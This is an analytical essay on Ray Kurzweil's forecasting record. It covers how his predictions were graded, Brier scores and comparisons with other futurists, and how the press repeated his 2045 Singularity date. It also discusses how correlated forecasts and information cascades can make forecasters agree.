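Very lenient readings can also make a prediction true before the forecaster makes it. In February 2005 Kurzweil told the TED conference that computers would be so small by 2010 that they would disappear into people's clothes and surroundings. Taken literally, this was false. Rennie replies that if it meant phones and other small devices would do the work of computers, it had already happened, because the BlackBerry and Treo smartphones came out in 2002 and some of the audience probably had one with them.

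Kurzweil often defends his predictions by appealing to their exact wording. Critics said he was wrong that computer displays would project images directly onto people's eyes. He answered that a few such displays existed and that he had never said they would be common. He had, however, predicted that people would commonly use translation software for phone calls between languages. He defended that prediction by saying that translation apps had appeared on smartphones at the end of 2009 and that "commonly" does not mean everywhere. In both cases, he treated a few products on the market as enough to make the prediction correct.

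Kurzweil's weakest defense is of his prediction that three-dimensional chips would be in common use by 2009. In January 2010 he wrote that many if not most chips then in production were three-dimensional, but in the October document he limited that claim to image sensors and chips with tiny moving parts. He still denied that the prediction was false, although he cited analysts who expected one main type of three-dimensional chip to reach 6% of the semiconductor market by 2015.

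Kurzweil's complaint about selection is stronger. A critic who picks seven failures out of 108 predictions hasn't measured his accuracy, and one commentator he mentions listed three hits and five misses and ignored the rest. The volunteers addressed this complaint by grading every prediction, but they may have been biased too. A reader of the 2013 results suggested that graders tend not to know how far the newest technology has spread, which would make them too harsh, and proposed showing them Kurzweil's evidence to see how many verdicts changed. That would be a good experiment, and it would also show how much of the disagreement is about facts and how much is about wording.

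Forecasters generally seem to grade themselves generously. In the blog post *More on Technological Forecasting Accuracy*, a futurist graded forecasts about 2025 that he had helped to make in the 1990s. He found 66% correct and 22% essentially correct, or 88% in total, and thought Kurzweil's own grading was basically sound. Forecasters remember what they meant, so they can honestly count a forecast as correct when a stranger who has only the printed sentence would count it as wrong.

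### How to add up the verdicts

Even people who accept the volunteers' verdicts calculate different scores from them. In 2020, 12% of all verdicts were "true", but the volunteers often disagreed about the same prediction, so this does not mean that 12% of the predictions were true. Luu objected that averaging the verdicts for each prediction and rounding to the nearest point on the scale makes only 3 of the 105 predictions true and 32 false.

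*Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions* (2022), a reply on Less Wrong, accepts Luu's description of the data but objects that averaging gives too much weight to a few eccentric graders. By averaging, 3% of the 105 predictions count as true. Using the median verdict raises the share to 6% (6 predictions), and using the most common verdict raises it to 13% (14 predictions).

Graders disagreed about Kurzweil's prediction on cochlear implants, which restore some hearing to deaf people. The most common verdict was "true", but many graders answered "weakly false" or "false", and the average fell about halfway between "weakly true" and "undecidable". The reply suggests that they interpreted "very effective" and "widely used" differently. Because Kurzweil never specified what he meant by such terms, counting the votes more carefully cannot produce a right answer.

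### Lateness

Kurzweil counts a prediction as essentially correct if it comes true a few years late, and he points out that his book gave its predictions by decade. He had forecast that a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009. When he graded his predictions, IBM was building such a machine and planned to start it in 2012. It would be nearly eight times faster than the fastest computer of 2010.

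An error of three years matters for something that doubles every year, because it amounts to a factor of eight. Kurzweil also says his method is for getting the timing right. He says he began to study trends because most inventions fail by arriving too early or too late. A company that had planned around the 2009 date would have had to survive three more years without the machine.

Kurzweil's best argument for tolerating predictions that miss by a few years uses his bet against Mitchell Kapor about the Turing test. In a film Kurzweil made, a computer character fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kapor wins the money, but Kurzweil asks whose view of the future was right, since Kapor's side expected machines to need centuries to pass, if they ever did. This is a strong reply if the question is whether machines will reach human level this century, but it doesn't help someone decide whether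 to rely on the predicted year.

Other forecasters have made it easier to tell when their predictions are late. On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks attached dates to his predictions and promised to review them every January for 32 years. In his third review, Brooks (2021) admitted that one prediction had been hot-headed. He graded his own predictions, but he had committed to the review schedule before he knew the results.

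### Difficulty and independence

A high score shows little forecasting skill if the predictions were easy. Luu gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100% and explained that Caplan mostly makes very conservative predictions and bets against people who make rash ones. Armstrong told his volunteers to ignore difficulty, so "computers will get faster" would have counted as a full success.

Rennie doubts that even Kurzweil's celebrated forecast of a world online was difficult to make. Kurzweil wrote in 1990 that portable computers would give people access to international networks of libraries and databases. The French government had been handing out free terminals for its Minitel network since 1981, and by 1987 people were using almost three million of them to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers. But many people who knew about Minitel in 1990 did not expect the rest of the world to follow.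 The *New York Times* had reported in 1987 that the American version of this vision had "proved illusory". Almost any correct forecast looks obvious afterwards, and that bias is hard to adjust for.

Many of Kurzweil's predictions also depend on each other, because rapid improvement in chips would make his forecasts about laptops, supercomputers and speech recognition all more likely to come true. A commenter on Armstrong's results pointed out that someone could make a thousand predictions about computer speed, and nearly all of them would succeed or fail together. This dependence makes the score less informative. If Kurzweil's 172 statements were independent, a success rate near 48% would have a margin of error of about 7 points either way. If they amounted to only 20 independent bets (a number chosen for illustration), the margin would be about 22 points, and the record would be consistent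 with both a poor forecaster and a very good one.

### Comparison with other forecasters

Armstrong wrote that even 30% accuracy is much better than chance, but he had no figure for chance. Most specific claims that someone might invent about the future would turn out false, so the 50% rate natural to yes-or-no questions does not apply. A better test would be to compare Kurzweil's record with that of another person who made similar predictions.

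Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether poor forecasting in the past was a reason to dismiss his own view that AI could make this the most important century in history. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), he commissioned the research group Arb to search the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein for predictions at least 30 years ahead. He chose these writers because they were famous for their stories, so he could not be accused of picking people for their lucky guesses.

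The table leaves out undecided cases and counts Kurzweil's weakly true statements as correct.

| Forecaster | Years ahead | Correct, of those decided |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 30 or more | 44% |
| Clarke | 30 or more | 47% |
| Heinlein | 30 or more | 32% |
| Kurzweil, for 2009 (nine volunteers) | 10 | 48% |
| Kurzweil, for 2019 | 20 | 26% |

Kurzweil's ten-year predictions were about as accurate as Asimov's and Clarke's over thirty years or more, but his twenty-year predictions were less accurate than those of Asimov, Clarke or Heinlein. The comparison is rough, and it is unfair to Kurzweil in one respect, because he named a year and could miss it, while Arb filled in a date for most of the writers' predictions. Arb also rated the difficulty of the writers' predictions from 1, for something people already generally knew, to 5, for a prescient claim with no trend behind it. On predictions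 rated 4 or 5, Clarke's score rose to 58% and Heinlein's fell to 6%. Without similar ratings for Kurzweil, we can't tell whether his score would rise or fall on harder predictions.

Luu graded every forecaster himself, so his percentages can be compared with one another. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10%, so Kurzweil's 7% is ordinary for a famous futurist under a very strict grader. The programmer Steve Yegge, who wrote about the industry he worked in, got 50%. Luu admits that he chose the more accurate forecasters from memory, which probably inflates their scores.

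### Confidence and the Brier score

A forecaster who is right half the time can still be useful if he says he is only 50% sure. The match between stated confidence and results is called calibration, and the **Brier score** is one way to include it in a grade. For each prediction, take the probability the forecaster gave, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares:

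Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Here *N* is the number of predictions, *p* the stated probability and *o* the outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, because 0.5² is 0.25. Someone who is certain and always wrong scores 1.

Kurzweil gave no probabilities in 1999, so any Brier score for him requires an assumption. If he was certain of every statement about 2009, each hit scores 0 and each miss scores 1, so the average is the share of misses. Armstrong and colleagues report that the nine volunteers gave 146 verdicts of true, 82 weakly true, 73 weakly false, 172 false and 58 undecided. If the weak verdicts count in full and the undecided ones are excluded, 245 of 473 were misses, which gives a score of 0.52, about twice as bad as the 0.25 he would have scored by saying 50% every time.

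The score depends heavily on how sure Kurzweil is assumed to have been of each statement. It improves to 0.42 if he was 90% sure and to 0.35 if he was 80% sure. If he was certain, his own grading would give an excellent 0.14, even with partly correct predictions counted as misses. The volunteers' verdicts on his predictions for 2019 would give 0.74.

Predictions can be informative despite a poor Brier score. A sceptic in 1999 who gave each statement only a 20% chance because it was so specific would have scored 0.33 for 2009, since far more than 20% of the statements came true. That is also worse than the 0.25 from giving every statement a 50% chance. Karnofsky finds that past forecasters often got 40–50% of interesting predictions right and looked foolish mainly because they had sounded so sure, at a time when few people attached probabilities to forecasts. By that standard, Kurzweil's predictions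 for 2009 were informative, but he sounded too sure of them.

### What he got right

Armstrong and colleagues call a score of 42% impressive for predictions this specific. As an example, they quote Kurzweil's claim that people would link idle computers on the internet into supercomputers with the hardware capacity of a human brain. A vaguer prediction, such as that computers would co-operate more, would have been scored as correct. Karnofsky rates Kurzweil's record between "mediocre" and "fine", because his predictions were too aggressive overall but included some notable hits.

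In his 1990 book, Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997. This is one of his clearest successes because the prediction had a date and an unambiguous test.

He may also have been better at some subjects than others. A commenter who looked through the predictions for 2019 thought Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but done much better on software. He expected computer chips made of carbon nanotubes, which never replaced silicon. But he also expected live captions for deaf people, translation apps in ordinary conversation, and the wide use of large neural networks, which the commenter thinks people in 1999 would have dismissed. These came true only shortly before the deadline. This is one reader's impression, but sorting the published verdicts by subject would test it. If the pattern is real,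 it matters for his AI dates, because human-level AI is mostly a question of software.

Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 has held up well so far. In 2010, Rennie reported that neuroscientists and AI researchers found the schedule highly unrealistic and said nobody had more than the faintest idea how to build such a machine. Half the researchers in the Cybernews poll now expect AGI by about 2029 or think it already exists. Kurzweil deserves credit for holding a view for decades that many specialists have since moved towards. The forecast is still open, though, and their agreement doesn't show that it will prove correct.

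### Gadgets and the date of the Singularity

Volunteers judged Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 much less accurate than those for 2009. Accuracy would probably fall further for 2045, which was forty years away when he chose it. Different grading rules may explain part of the drop between 2009 and 2019. Armstrong allowed two extra years for the 2009 predictions, but *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, his 2020 call for volunteers, told graders to judge the world as it was in 2019 and ignore the effects of COVID-19. That excluded the remote teaching that spread a few months later, although a crisis measure would have been weak evidence for a forecast about normal life.

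Many of Kurzweil's most inaccurate predictions for 2019 concern how people would use technology in daily life. He expected phone calls to routinely include three-dimensional images so convincing that a person could be fooled about who was in the room. Besides faster chips, this required companies to make comfortable, cheap equipment that people wanted.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that Kurzweil's model of exponential growth in computing deserves more trust than his personal judgement, since his generous self-grading suggests that he learns little from his mistakes. That is good advice for forecasting computing power, but it is harder to follow for 2045, because that date also depends on his judgement that the billionfold threshold was the right one and that so much computing would transform human life. His gadget predictions also required him to judge how more powerful computers would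 affect people, and he was often wrong.

The record also gives some idea of how late the Singularity might be. The supercomputer Kurzweil predicted ten years ahead arrived three years late. If his forecasts are always about three years late, the Singularity would come in 2048. If the delay is instead 30% of the forecast's length, a forty-year forecast would be twelve years late, which would put the Singularity in 2057. One machine is far too little evidence to determine the size of the correction. But the worse results for 2019 fit a proportional delay better, since a constant delay of a few years should not have made the longer forecasts so much less accurate.

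The success or failure of Kurzweil's predictions about gadgets is weak evidence about whether a Singularity will happen at all. People could wear computers in their earrings without ever building a machine that designs better machines, or build one while still carrying phones in their pockets. His 2029 forecast is a far more relevant test because it concerns machine intelligence directly and, at least for the Turing test, has rules negotiated for his bet with Kapor.

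## How the press and institutions spread one person's date

Kurzweil has a mixed forecasting record, and he has kept 2045 as his date for the Singularity since 2005. Even so, outlets in at least six countries reported the date as news in 2026. Several of them retold one magazine article from 2024. They added almost no evidence for the date and rarely named anyone who disagreed with it.

### A countdown from 2045

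In July 2024, a month after Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Nearer*, the American magazine Popular Mechanics ran *A Scientist Says Humans Will Reach the Singularity Within 21 Years*. A year later, Orf (2025) changed the number to 20 in *A Scientist Says Humans Will Reach the Singularity Within 20 Years*. Popular Mechanics' *Scientist Says Humans Will Reach the Singularity Within 20 Years* (2025) was still circulating that December with the opening sentences of the 2024 article. Each figure is 2045 minus the current year, so in 2026 the number became 19.

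The magazine updated the article's countdown to the Singularity but not its countdown to AGI. In 2024 Kurzweil told a TED audience that he was sticking with "five years" for AGI, which meant 2029. He gave Science Friday the same figure but said AGI would probably come sooner. *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina* (Orf, 2026), a Croatian translation that the newspaper Glas Slavonije printed on 7 November, has the new figure of 19 years for the Singularity but still has the old five years for AGI. A reader who took the five years literally would expect AGI in 2031.

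Other outlets had retold the story by then. Sputnik Türkiye's *Fütürist Kurzweil’den ‘insanlık tekilliğe 19 yıl içinde ulaşacak’ iddiası* (2026) followed the article closely in January, as did the Hungarian site Origo in February. The Russian state agency RIA Novosti wrote its own account of Kurzweil's forecasts in March. Peru's La República repeated the same dates in *Un científico predice una fusión entre la humanidad y la inteligencia artificial* (2026), as did Hungary's ma.hu in *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026). The Romanian agency Mediafax took the dates from the Spanish newspaper AS.

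| When in 2026 | Outlet | What it added | Support for the date | Who disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Sputnik Türkiye | The number 19 | Kurzweil's book and interview, one Oxford professor | Unnamed experts in 1999 |
| February | Origo | Advice to be a little sceptical about dates | Much the same | Unnamed scientists in 1999 |
| March | RIA Novosti | The 86% claim and a story about Stanford | Kurzweil's own statements | A Stanford audience, as he remembers it |
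| August | La República | A reminder that technology forecasts often fail | Kurzweil's book | Unnamed researchers |
| September | ma.hu | The point that 2029 will be an early test | Kurzweil's book | Unnamed experts in 1999 |
| By October | Mediafax | Digital copies of people, runaway nanorobots | Kurzweil's book and interview | One line from a book review |
| November | Orf, in Glas Slavonije | Nothing of substance | Kurzweil's book and interviews, two Oxford professors | Unnamed experts in 1999 |

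The book review in the Romanian version appeared in the Washington Post. The reviewer remarked that Kurzweil was "somehow, still" excited about merging with machines, a comment that doesn't address his date for the Singularity.

Two Argentine outlets did report something that had happened since 2024. Ámbito's *Humanos e Inteligencia Artificial* describes research, funded by the US National Institutes of Health, in which people with paralysis used a brain interface to make a digital avatar speak and gesture. But Ámbito notes that such work aims to restore lost abilities and is far from making a healthy person more intelligent. C5N's *Aseguran que la fusión entre el cerebro humano y la inteligencia artificial* adds that no existing device can travel through the brain to increase anyone's intelligence. The research makes a merger of brain and AI slightly easier to imagine, but it gives no reason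 to predict 2045 rather than 2060 or 2100.

Some coverage also obscured the fact that the forecast came from one person. Ámbito's headline credits the prediction to "science". Ra2ej's *A Scientist Says Humans Will Reach The Singularity Within 19 Years*, on an Arabic portal, credits one scientist in the headline but opens with what "some say". A reader who saw all these versions could easily think that several people had each arrived at the same year.

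Descriptions of the event also varied between outlets. In Popular Mechanics it is a merger of people and machines, and on the Arabic portal it is the point where computers surpass everything humans do. RIA Novosti reports Kurzweil as calling it the moment when people can no longer control AI. Reta, in Los Andes' *Un científico anticipó el fin del envejecimiento*, leads with the end of ageing, and Correio do Estado's *Cientista prevê que humanos poderão parar de envelhecer a partir de 2032* gives a separate date, 2032, for when people may be able to stop ageing. The New Republic's *The Prophet*, a review of the 2024 book, calls Kurzweil's Singularity "somewhat hard to pin down by design". Whether or not Kurzweil intended it, the vagueness lets editors attach the year to whatever their readers care about most.

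### Copied mistakes and missing critics

Two mistakes show how little news outlets checked. According to the Popular Mechanics article, Kurzweil thought in 1999 that AGI would arrive once a machine could do a trillion calculations per second, which he expected in 2029. That speed is a ten-thousandth of Kurzweil's working figure for one brain, and gamers already own graphics cards that are a hundred times faster. Wherever the figure came from, Sputnik Türkiye, Origo and Glas Slavonije all repeated it. Origo also explained it using the word *trillió*, which in Hungarian means a number a million times larger.

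The second mistake is harmless, but it spread the same way. Orf's 2025 version traces the word "singularity" to quantum physics, and so do the Turkish and Hungarian retellings. A long TIME article on Kurzweil correctly traces it to astrophysics, where it describes the inside of a black hole.

The article cites two experts in support of Kurzweil, but neither gives a year. Marcus du Sautoy, a mathematician at Oxford, told the magazine that "we're headed towards a hybrid future", and the article reports that Nick Bostrom also thought some kind of merger inevitable. Diario UNO's *Científico profetiza que estamos a 21 años del cambio más importante*, an Argentine retelling of the 2024 version, also uses du Sautoy to show that Kurzweil isn't alone. Du Sautoy does share his expectation of a merger, but the headline claims that the change is 21 years away.

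The Croatian version ends by saying, too generously, that no evidence currently points against Kurzweil's forecast. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed, for example, expect human-level machines well after 2029. Critics were also easy to find. Three weeks earlier, in *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin (2026) had reprinted his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book under a subtitle comparing superhuman AI to fusion power, always twenty years away.

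Longer articles have sometimes quoted a critic. Kushner's magazine profile *When Humans & Machines Merge* quotes Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, who calls the Singularity "a new religion" and says fanatics always expect the end of time within their own lives. Asked whether he could be wrong, Kurzweil conceded that the Singularity might take a few years longer. Lanier attacks the believers' psychology, and the exchange doesn't cover doubling times or the billionfold threshold.

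### The 86% figure and the Stanford meeting

The claim that Kurzweil is right 86% of the time rests on his own grading of 147 predictions about 2009. Luu found the claim in an article by Peter Diamandis, the entrepreneur who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil. Diamandis described the 147 as the predictions Kurzweil had made since the 1990s, and pointed readers to Wikipedia's list of them rather than to a grading of them.

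Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims the singularity will happen by 2045* (2017) also refers to 147 predictions "since the 1990s". The phrase makes a score for one chapter look like a career average. Nobody recalculates the score, so later failures don't lower it. Volunteers marked Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 far lower than those for 2009, yet RIA Novosti was still reporting 86% in the present tense in March 2026. Both outlets do make clear that the number is Kurzweil's own.

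Other outlets repeated the praise without the number. TheBlaze (2012) introduced Kurzweil as a "ridiculously accurate futurist". In 2024, La Razón's *Un científico pone fecha al momento en el que los humanos habrán* described his predictions to Spanish readers as always right, a claim Kurzweil himself has never made.

Kurzweil's story about Stanford makes his 2029 forecast look bolder. RIA Novosti quotes him as saying that his 1999 forecast alarmed people, so Stanford organised a conference of 1,000 people to discuss it. He says they agreed that it would happen but thought it would take 100 years instead of 30. RIA Novosti gives no source for this except his memory. Popular Mechanics reports that unnamed experts scoffed in 1999 and expected it to take a century or more, an account that may well come from the same story.

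Kurzweil may be thinking of *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, a symposium that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter organised at Stanford on 1 April 2000. Kurzweil and Hans Moravec both spoke there. If that was the meeting, its title already contained the hundred-year timeframe before anyone in the audience answered. A public audience is also not a sample of AI researchers, and informed opinion at the time was not unanimous, since Vinge had already published a forecast range ending in 2030.

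The starting point determines how far the experts seem to have moved towards Kurzweil's view. If they expected human-level AI in 2099 and now expect it in 2042, they have moved 57 years. Measured from AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, the shift is 19 years, which is still a large change in his favour and rests on records that anyone can check.

### "Within the next six months"

Popular Mechanics also published a much earlier date for the Singularity. In September 2025 a blog reposted its article *Humanity May Achieve the Singularity Within the Next 6 Months, Scientists Suggest* (2025). By January 2026 the same text was on the magazine's website under the title *Humanity May Achieve the Singularity Within the Next 3 Months, Scientists Suggest* (2026). Kiernan (2025) had already reported in March 2025, in *The Singularity is Coming, The Singularity… Oh, Who Really Knows?*, that experts were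 talking of twelve months. Twelve months from March 2025 and six from September both end in March 2026, and three months from January end in April, so this was another countdown to a fixed date. That date passed without a Singularity by either Good's test or Kurzweil's.

The article refers to "scientists" but attributes the six months to one person, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. His view probably goes back to an October 2024 essay, in which he wrote that "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer. His possible early date for powerful AI thus became a suggested date for the Singularity.

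The rest of the article is about forecasts collected by the research firm AIMultiple, which don't support the headline. In *When Will AGI/Singularity Happen?*, Dilmegani analysed 8,590 predictions and reported in May 2025 that surveys of AI researchers pointed to AGI around 2040, compared with about 2060 a few years earlier. Entrepreneurs expected it around 2030. The magazine's editors chose the most extreme date for the headline.

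The collection in *AGI/Singularity* had grown to 10,000 predictions by November 2026, which is less impressive than it sounds. Dilmegani now puts AGI between the late 2020s and the early 2030s, drawing on 11 surveys with just over 6,000 participants, the views of 18 individual researchers, and forecasts from online communities. AI Impacts' 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, so if it is one of the eleven, it supplies nearly half the participants. Adding more people reduces sampling error, but it doesn't make the surveys comparable if they asked about different events.

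Kurzweil has kept his date of 2045, but it now seems cautious next to a forecast of three months. Honigmann, who reviewed Kurzweil's 2024 book for the *Spectator*, remarks that people once thought Kurzweil wildly over-optimistic and that he now looks conservative beside much of Silicon Valley.

### Fame and accuracy

Editors have good reasons to prefer a forecaster like Kurzweil, who has one theory and predicts one year for the Singularity. A range from 2030 to 2060 is hard to put in a headline. But this preference may favour people who forecast badly.

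The psychologist Philip Tetlock presented the best-known evidence for this in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). From the 1980s until 2003 he collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a country's growth speeding up, slowing down or staying much the same, and the expert gave each a probability. As a group, the experts did little better than they would have by giving each outcome a one-third chance, and they did worse than simple formulas that extended recent trends.

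Tetlock found that the experts whom journalists consulted most were, on average, less accurate than their obscure colleagues, largely because they were more overconfident. He also used a questionnaire to place experts on a scale from "hedgehogs", who explain most things by one big theory, to "foxes", who combine many small ones and change their minds more easily. Foxes forecast better. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions in their own specialism, where they knew enough to explain away whatever didn't fit their theory. Hedgehogs also make better television guests because they have a clear story and don't keep qualifying it, which would explain why the better-known experts were less accurate.

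The economist Bryan Caplan objected in 2007 that Tetlock had deliberately left out easy questions. Specialists will look ignorant if they are asked only about what they dispute, even if they know a great deal that the public doesn't. Tetlock's own data support Caplan, because a group of undergraduates did far worse than the experts. But experts are still too confident about hard questions, and the date of the Singularity is a very hard one.

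Kurzweil looks like a hedgehog, since he applies the law of accelerating returns to chips, medicine and the history of life. But he never filled in Tetlock's questionnaire, and computing power has followed a steadier trend than most of what Tetlock's experts had to forecast, so a single theory may work well for it. The study also reports averages, which can't show that a particular forecaster is wrong. Still, its results mean that Kurzweil's fame is no reason to trust his 2045 date more, and perhaps a reason to trust it slightly less.

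### Books, a university and a job at Google

In February 2011 TIME's cover read "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". Big Think's *Will You Live Forever?* noted that week that every edition of the magazine worldwide carried the same cover, and called it the most mainstream endorsement of the Singularity so far. Fourteen months earlier, *GQ*'s cover had advertised the Singularity as something freaky. TIME's wording doesn't match Kurzweil's forecast well. He expects medicine to start outpacing ageing in the early 2030s, and says accidents would still kill people even then.

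The *New York Times* had already run a long business feature on him. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* dismissed it as an "enormous puff piece" about a cult. That is needlessly harsh, but running the story in the business pages suggested that investors should take the idea seriously.

Kurzweil and Diamandis founded Singularity University in 2008, on a NASA research site in Silicon Valley. It has never been an accredited university, though its name suggests that academics have studied the Singularity and found the idea sound. It sells courses and conferences on fast-moving technologies, many of them to executives, who learn the vocabulary of exponential growth there. Because the two men founded it together, Diamandis's praise for Kurzweil's record comes from a business partner.

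Google hired Kurzweil at the end of 2012 as a director of engineering, to work on machine learning and language. Journalists have mentioned the job ever since, sometimes inflating it. RIA Novosti calls him Google's *tekhnicheskii direktor*, the usual Russian term for a chief technology officer, a post he has never held. The job is decent evidence that he understands software, but Google didn't hire him for his forecasts, so it isn't evidence of whether the company believes the Singularity will come in 2045.

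His bestselling books show that many people wanted to read about the Singularity, and publishers and editors reasonably respond to that demand. But each honour makes the next easier to get, so a reader who counts a cover, a university, a job and a bestseller as four separate reasons to believe the date is probably counting the same reputation several times.

### Forecasts that change what happens

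Sociologists of expectations study how forecasts affect the technology they describe. Mads Borup, Harro van Lente and two colleagues set out the approach in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006). They argue that a promise attracts money, staff and allies in the present. Van Lente had earlier described how a promise can become an obligation. Researchers say something is possible, funders put it on the agenda, and the people who took the money then have to deliver it, so a forecast can come true partly because people believed it.

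Moore's law is the standard example of a forecast that firms met because each expected the others to meet it. It began in 1965 as an observation by Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel. By the 1990s the industry was writing joint roadmaps that set out what improvements in materials and equipment each future generation of chips would need, and when. Equipment makers could invest years ahead because they knew when customers would want the next machine. A chipmaker that fell behind the schedule could expect to lose business to one that kept up.

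According to Honigmann, a dollar bought about 12 million computations per second in 2005 and 48 billion by the time of his review. That is a 4,000-fold gain, or twelve doublings at roughly 19 months each. A trend this steady could come from the nature of the technology or from firms working to a timetable, and we can't tell which from the trend alone. Expecting progress doesn't guarantee it, however, and the industry's plans did not prevent the overheating that held back chip speeds in the mid-2000s.

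We can use invented numbers to estimate how much belief in a predicted date might affect when the Singularity arrives. Suppose it is 20 years away at today's level of spending, and that progress speeds up with the square root of spending. If excitement about the date doubled investment, progress would be 1.4 times as fast and the wait would fall to about 14 years. If progress depended mostly on ideas that more money couldn't speed up, the wait would hardly change. Belief could therefore bring the date forward by several years without determining whether a Singularity happens at all.

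Kurzweil's 2045 forecast is unlikely to be self-fulfilling. Firms used Moore's law to plan what to build in the next two years, and they had customers who would notice a delay. No company is making production plans for a merger of humans and machines. OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is much closer to an industry roadmap, because a company can hire people and buy computers to meet it. If Kurzweil has influenced events, he has more likely done so by persuading engineers and investors that human-level AI was worth attempting than by getting anyone to aim for a particular year.

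### Whether coverage changes beliefs

The number of retellings doesn't show how many readers believed them. People often read such stories for fun, and a sceptic may share one to mock it.

In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about AI as a threat to human existence made people more concerned about catastrophe. It did not make them less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which worried them more than catastrophe throughout. Coverage can therefore change how people feel about AI, at least for the length of a survey. The researchers did not ask participants when they expected anything to happen.

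An experiment on dates could use the Popular Mechanics story. Researchers would give one group of readers the story as printed, a second group the story without Kurzweil's name, a third a version with a named critic and a range of dates, and a fourth an unrelated article. They would ask everyone for the year by which they think AGI has an even chance of arriving, and ask again a month later. The difference between the first two groups would measure the effect of Kurzweil's name. The third group would show whether adding one critic and a range of dates is enough to cancel that effect, a change an editor could make with one phone call.

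## How influence makes forecasts agree

Twenty forecasters who give similar dates for the Singularity may have worked them out separately, or they may have read the same papers, copied one another or deferred to someone famous. If they influenced one another or shared the same sources, their agreement may be worth little more than one person's opinion. When several newspapers retell one article about 2045, a reader can trace them all back to that article, but it is harder to tell how much evidence lies behind the forecasters' similar dates.

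### How many opinions twenty people amount to

Suppose *n* forecasters each give a date, and their errors all have the same variance, σ². Let *r* be the correlation between any two forecasters' errors. It is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same mistake. To get the variance of the average forecast, add up *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *r*σ², then divide by *n*²:

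variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

If *m* forecasters had unrelated errors, the variance of their average would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent forecasters who would be as informative as the real group:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Correlation of errors | 5 forecasters | 20 forecasters | 100 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
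| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If each forecaster is typically wrong by 15 years, the average of twenty independent forecasts is typically wrong by about 3 years. If the forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically wrong by about 11 years. Adding more forecasters hardly helps, because forecasts whose errors have a correlation of *r* are never worth more than 1/*r* independent ones. Even at a correlation of 0.1, AIMultiple's collection of 10,000 predictions would be worth about ten independent ones.

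In the formula, *r* measures how correlated the forecasters' errors are, not how similar their answers are. Twenty people with good watches will agree on the time because they are all nearly right. Nobody can measure *r* for Singularity forecasts until the Singularity happens, because the errors are unknown until then. Researchers could estimate it from AI forecasts that have already come due, though forecasts for next year may go wrong for different reasons than forecasts for 2045.

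### Information cascades

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) uses a simple model to show that copying can be sensible for each person and still leave a group badly informed. Suppose people say, one after another, whether human-level AI will arrive by 2045. At the start, yes and no are equally likely. Each person has private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time, and hears the earlier answers but not the reasons for them.

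The first person follows their own evidence, so the second can work out what that evidence was. If it conflicts with the second person's own, the two cancel out. If anyone left undecided follows their own evidence, the first two answers are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and differ the rest of the time.

If the first two people disagree, the third is in the same position as the first. If they agree, the third should give the same answer regardless of his or her own evidence, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. The fourth person knows this, so learns nothing from the third answer and follows as well, as does everyone afterwards. This is an information cascade, and the chance that it settles on the wrong answer is 0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 16%.

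A cascade starts within the first ten people about 99% of the time. Even if a thousand people then agree, they are right only 84% of the time, because their agreement depends on two pieces of evidence. If they had all written down their answers privately, the majority would almost certainly have been right.

The 16% figure depends on how undecided people choose. In the original model they toss a coin, which raises the figure to about 25%. The second person may then agree with the first only because of the coin toss, so two matching answers are weaker evidence. Even so, the third person still does best to follow them.

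The model also shows how a respected forecaster who speaks first can lead everyone else to ignore their own evidence. Suppose everyone knows that the first person's evidence is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%. The second person should defer to the first even when their own evidence disagrees, and so should everybody after that. The whole group then gives the first person's answer and is right 71% of the time. If the first person were right only 69% of the time, the second would trust their own evidence and reveal it by answering. I calculate from the model's rules that later people would then be right about 80% of the time.

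Cascades are also easy to break, because they rest on so little evidence. If someone publishes one contrary finding as strong as a single person's private evidence, the next person whose own evidence disagrees with the crowd is undecided again and speaks up. A better-informed person late in the sequence can also break a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that when private evidence is right 75% of the time, a group with no public findings ends up in the correct cascade 81% of the time. An average of ten findings per thousand people raises that to 98%.

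Real cases can closely resemble the model. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of patients who turned down good donor kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them.

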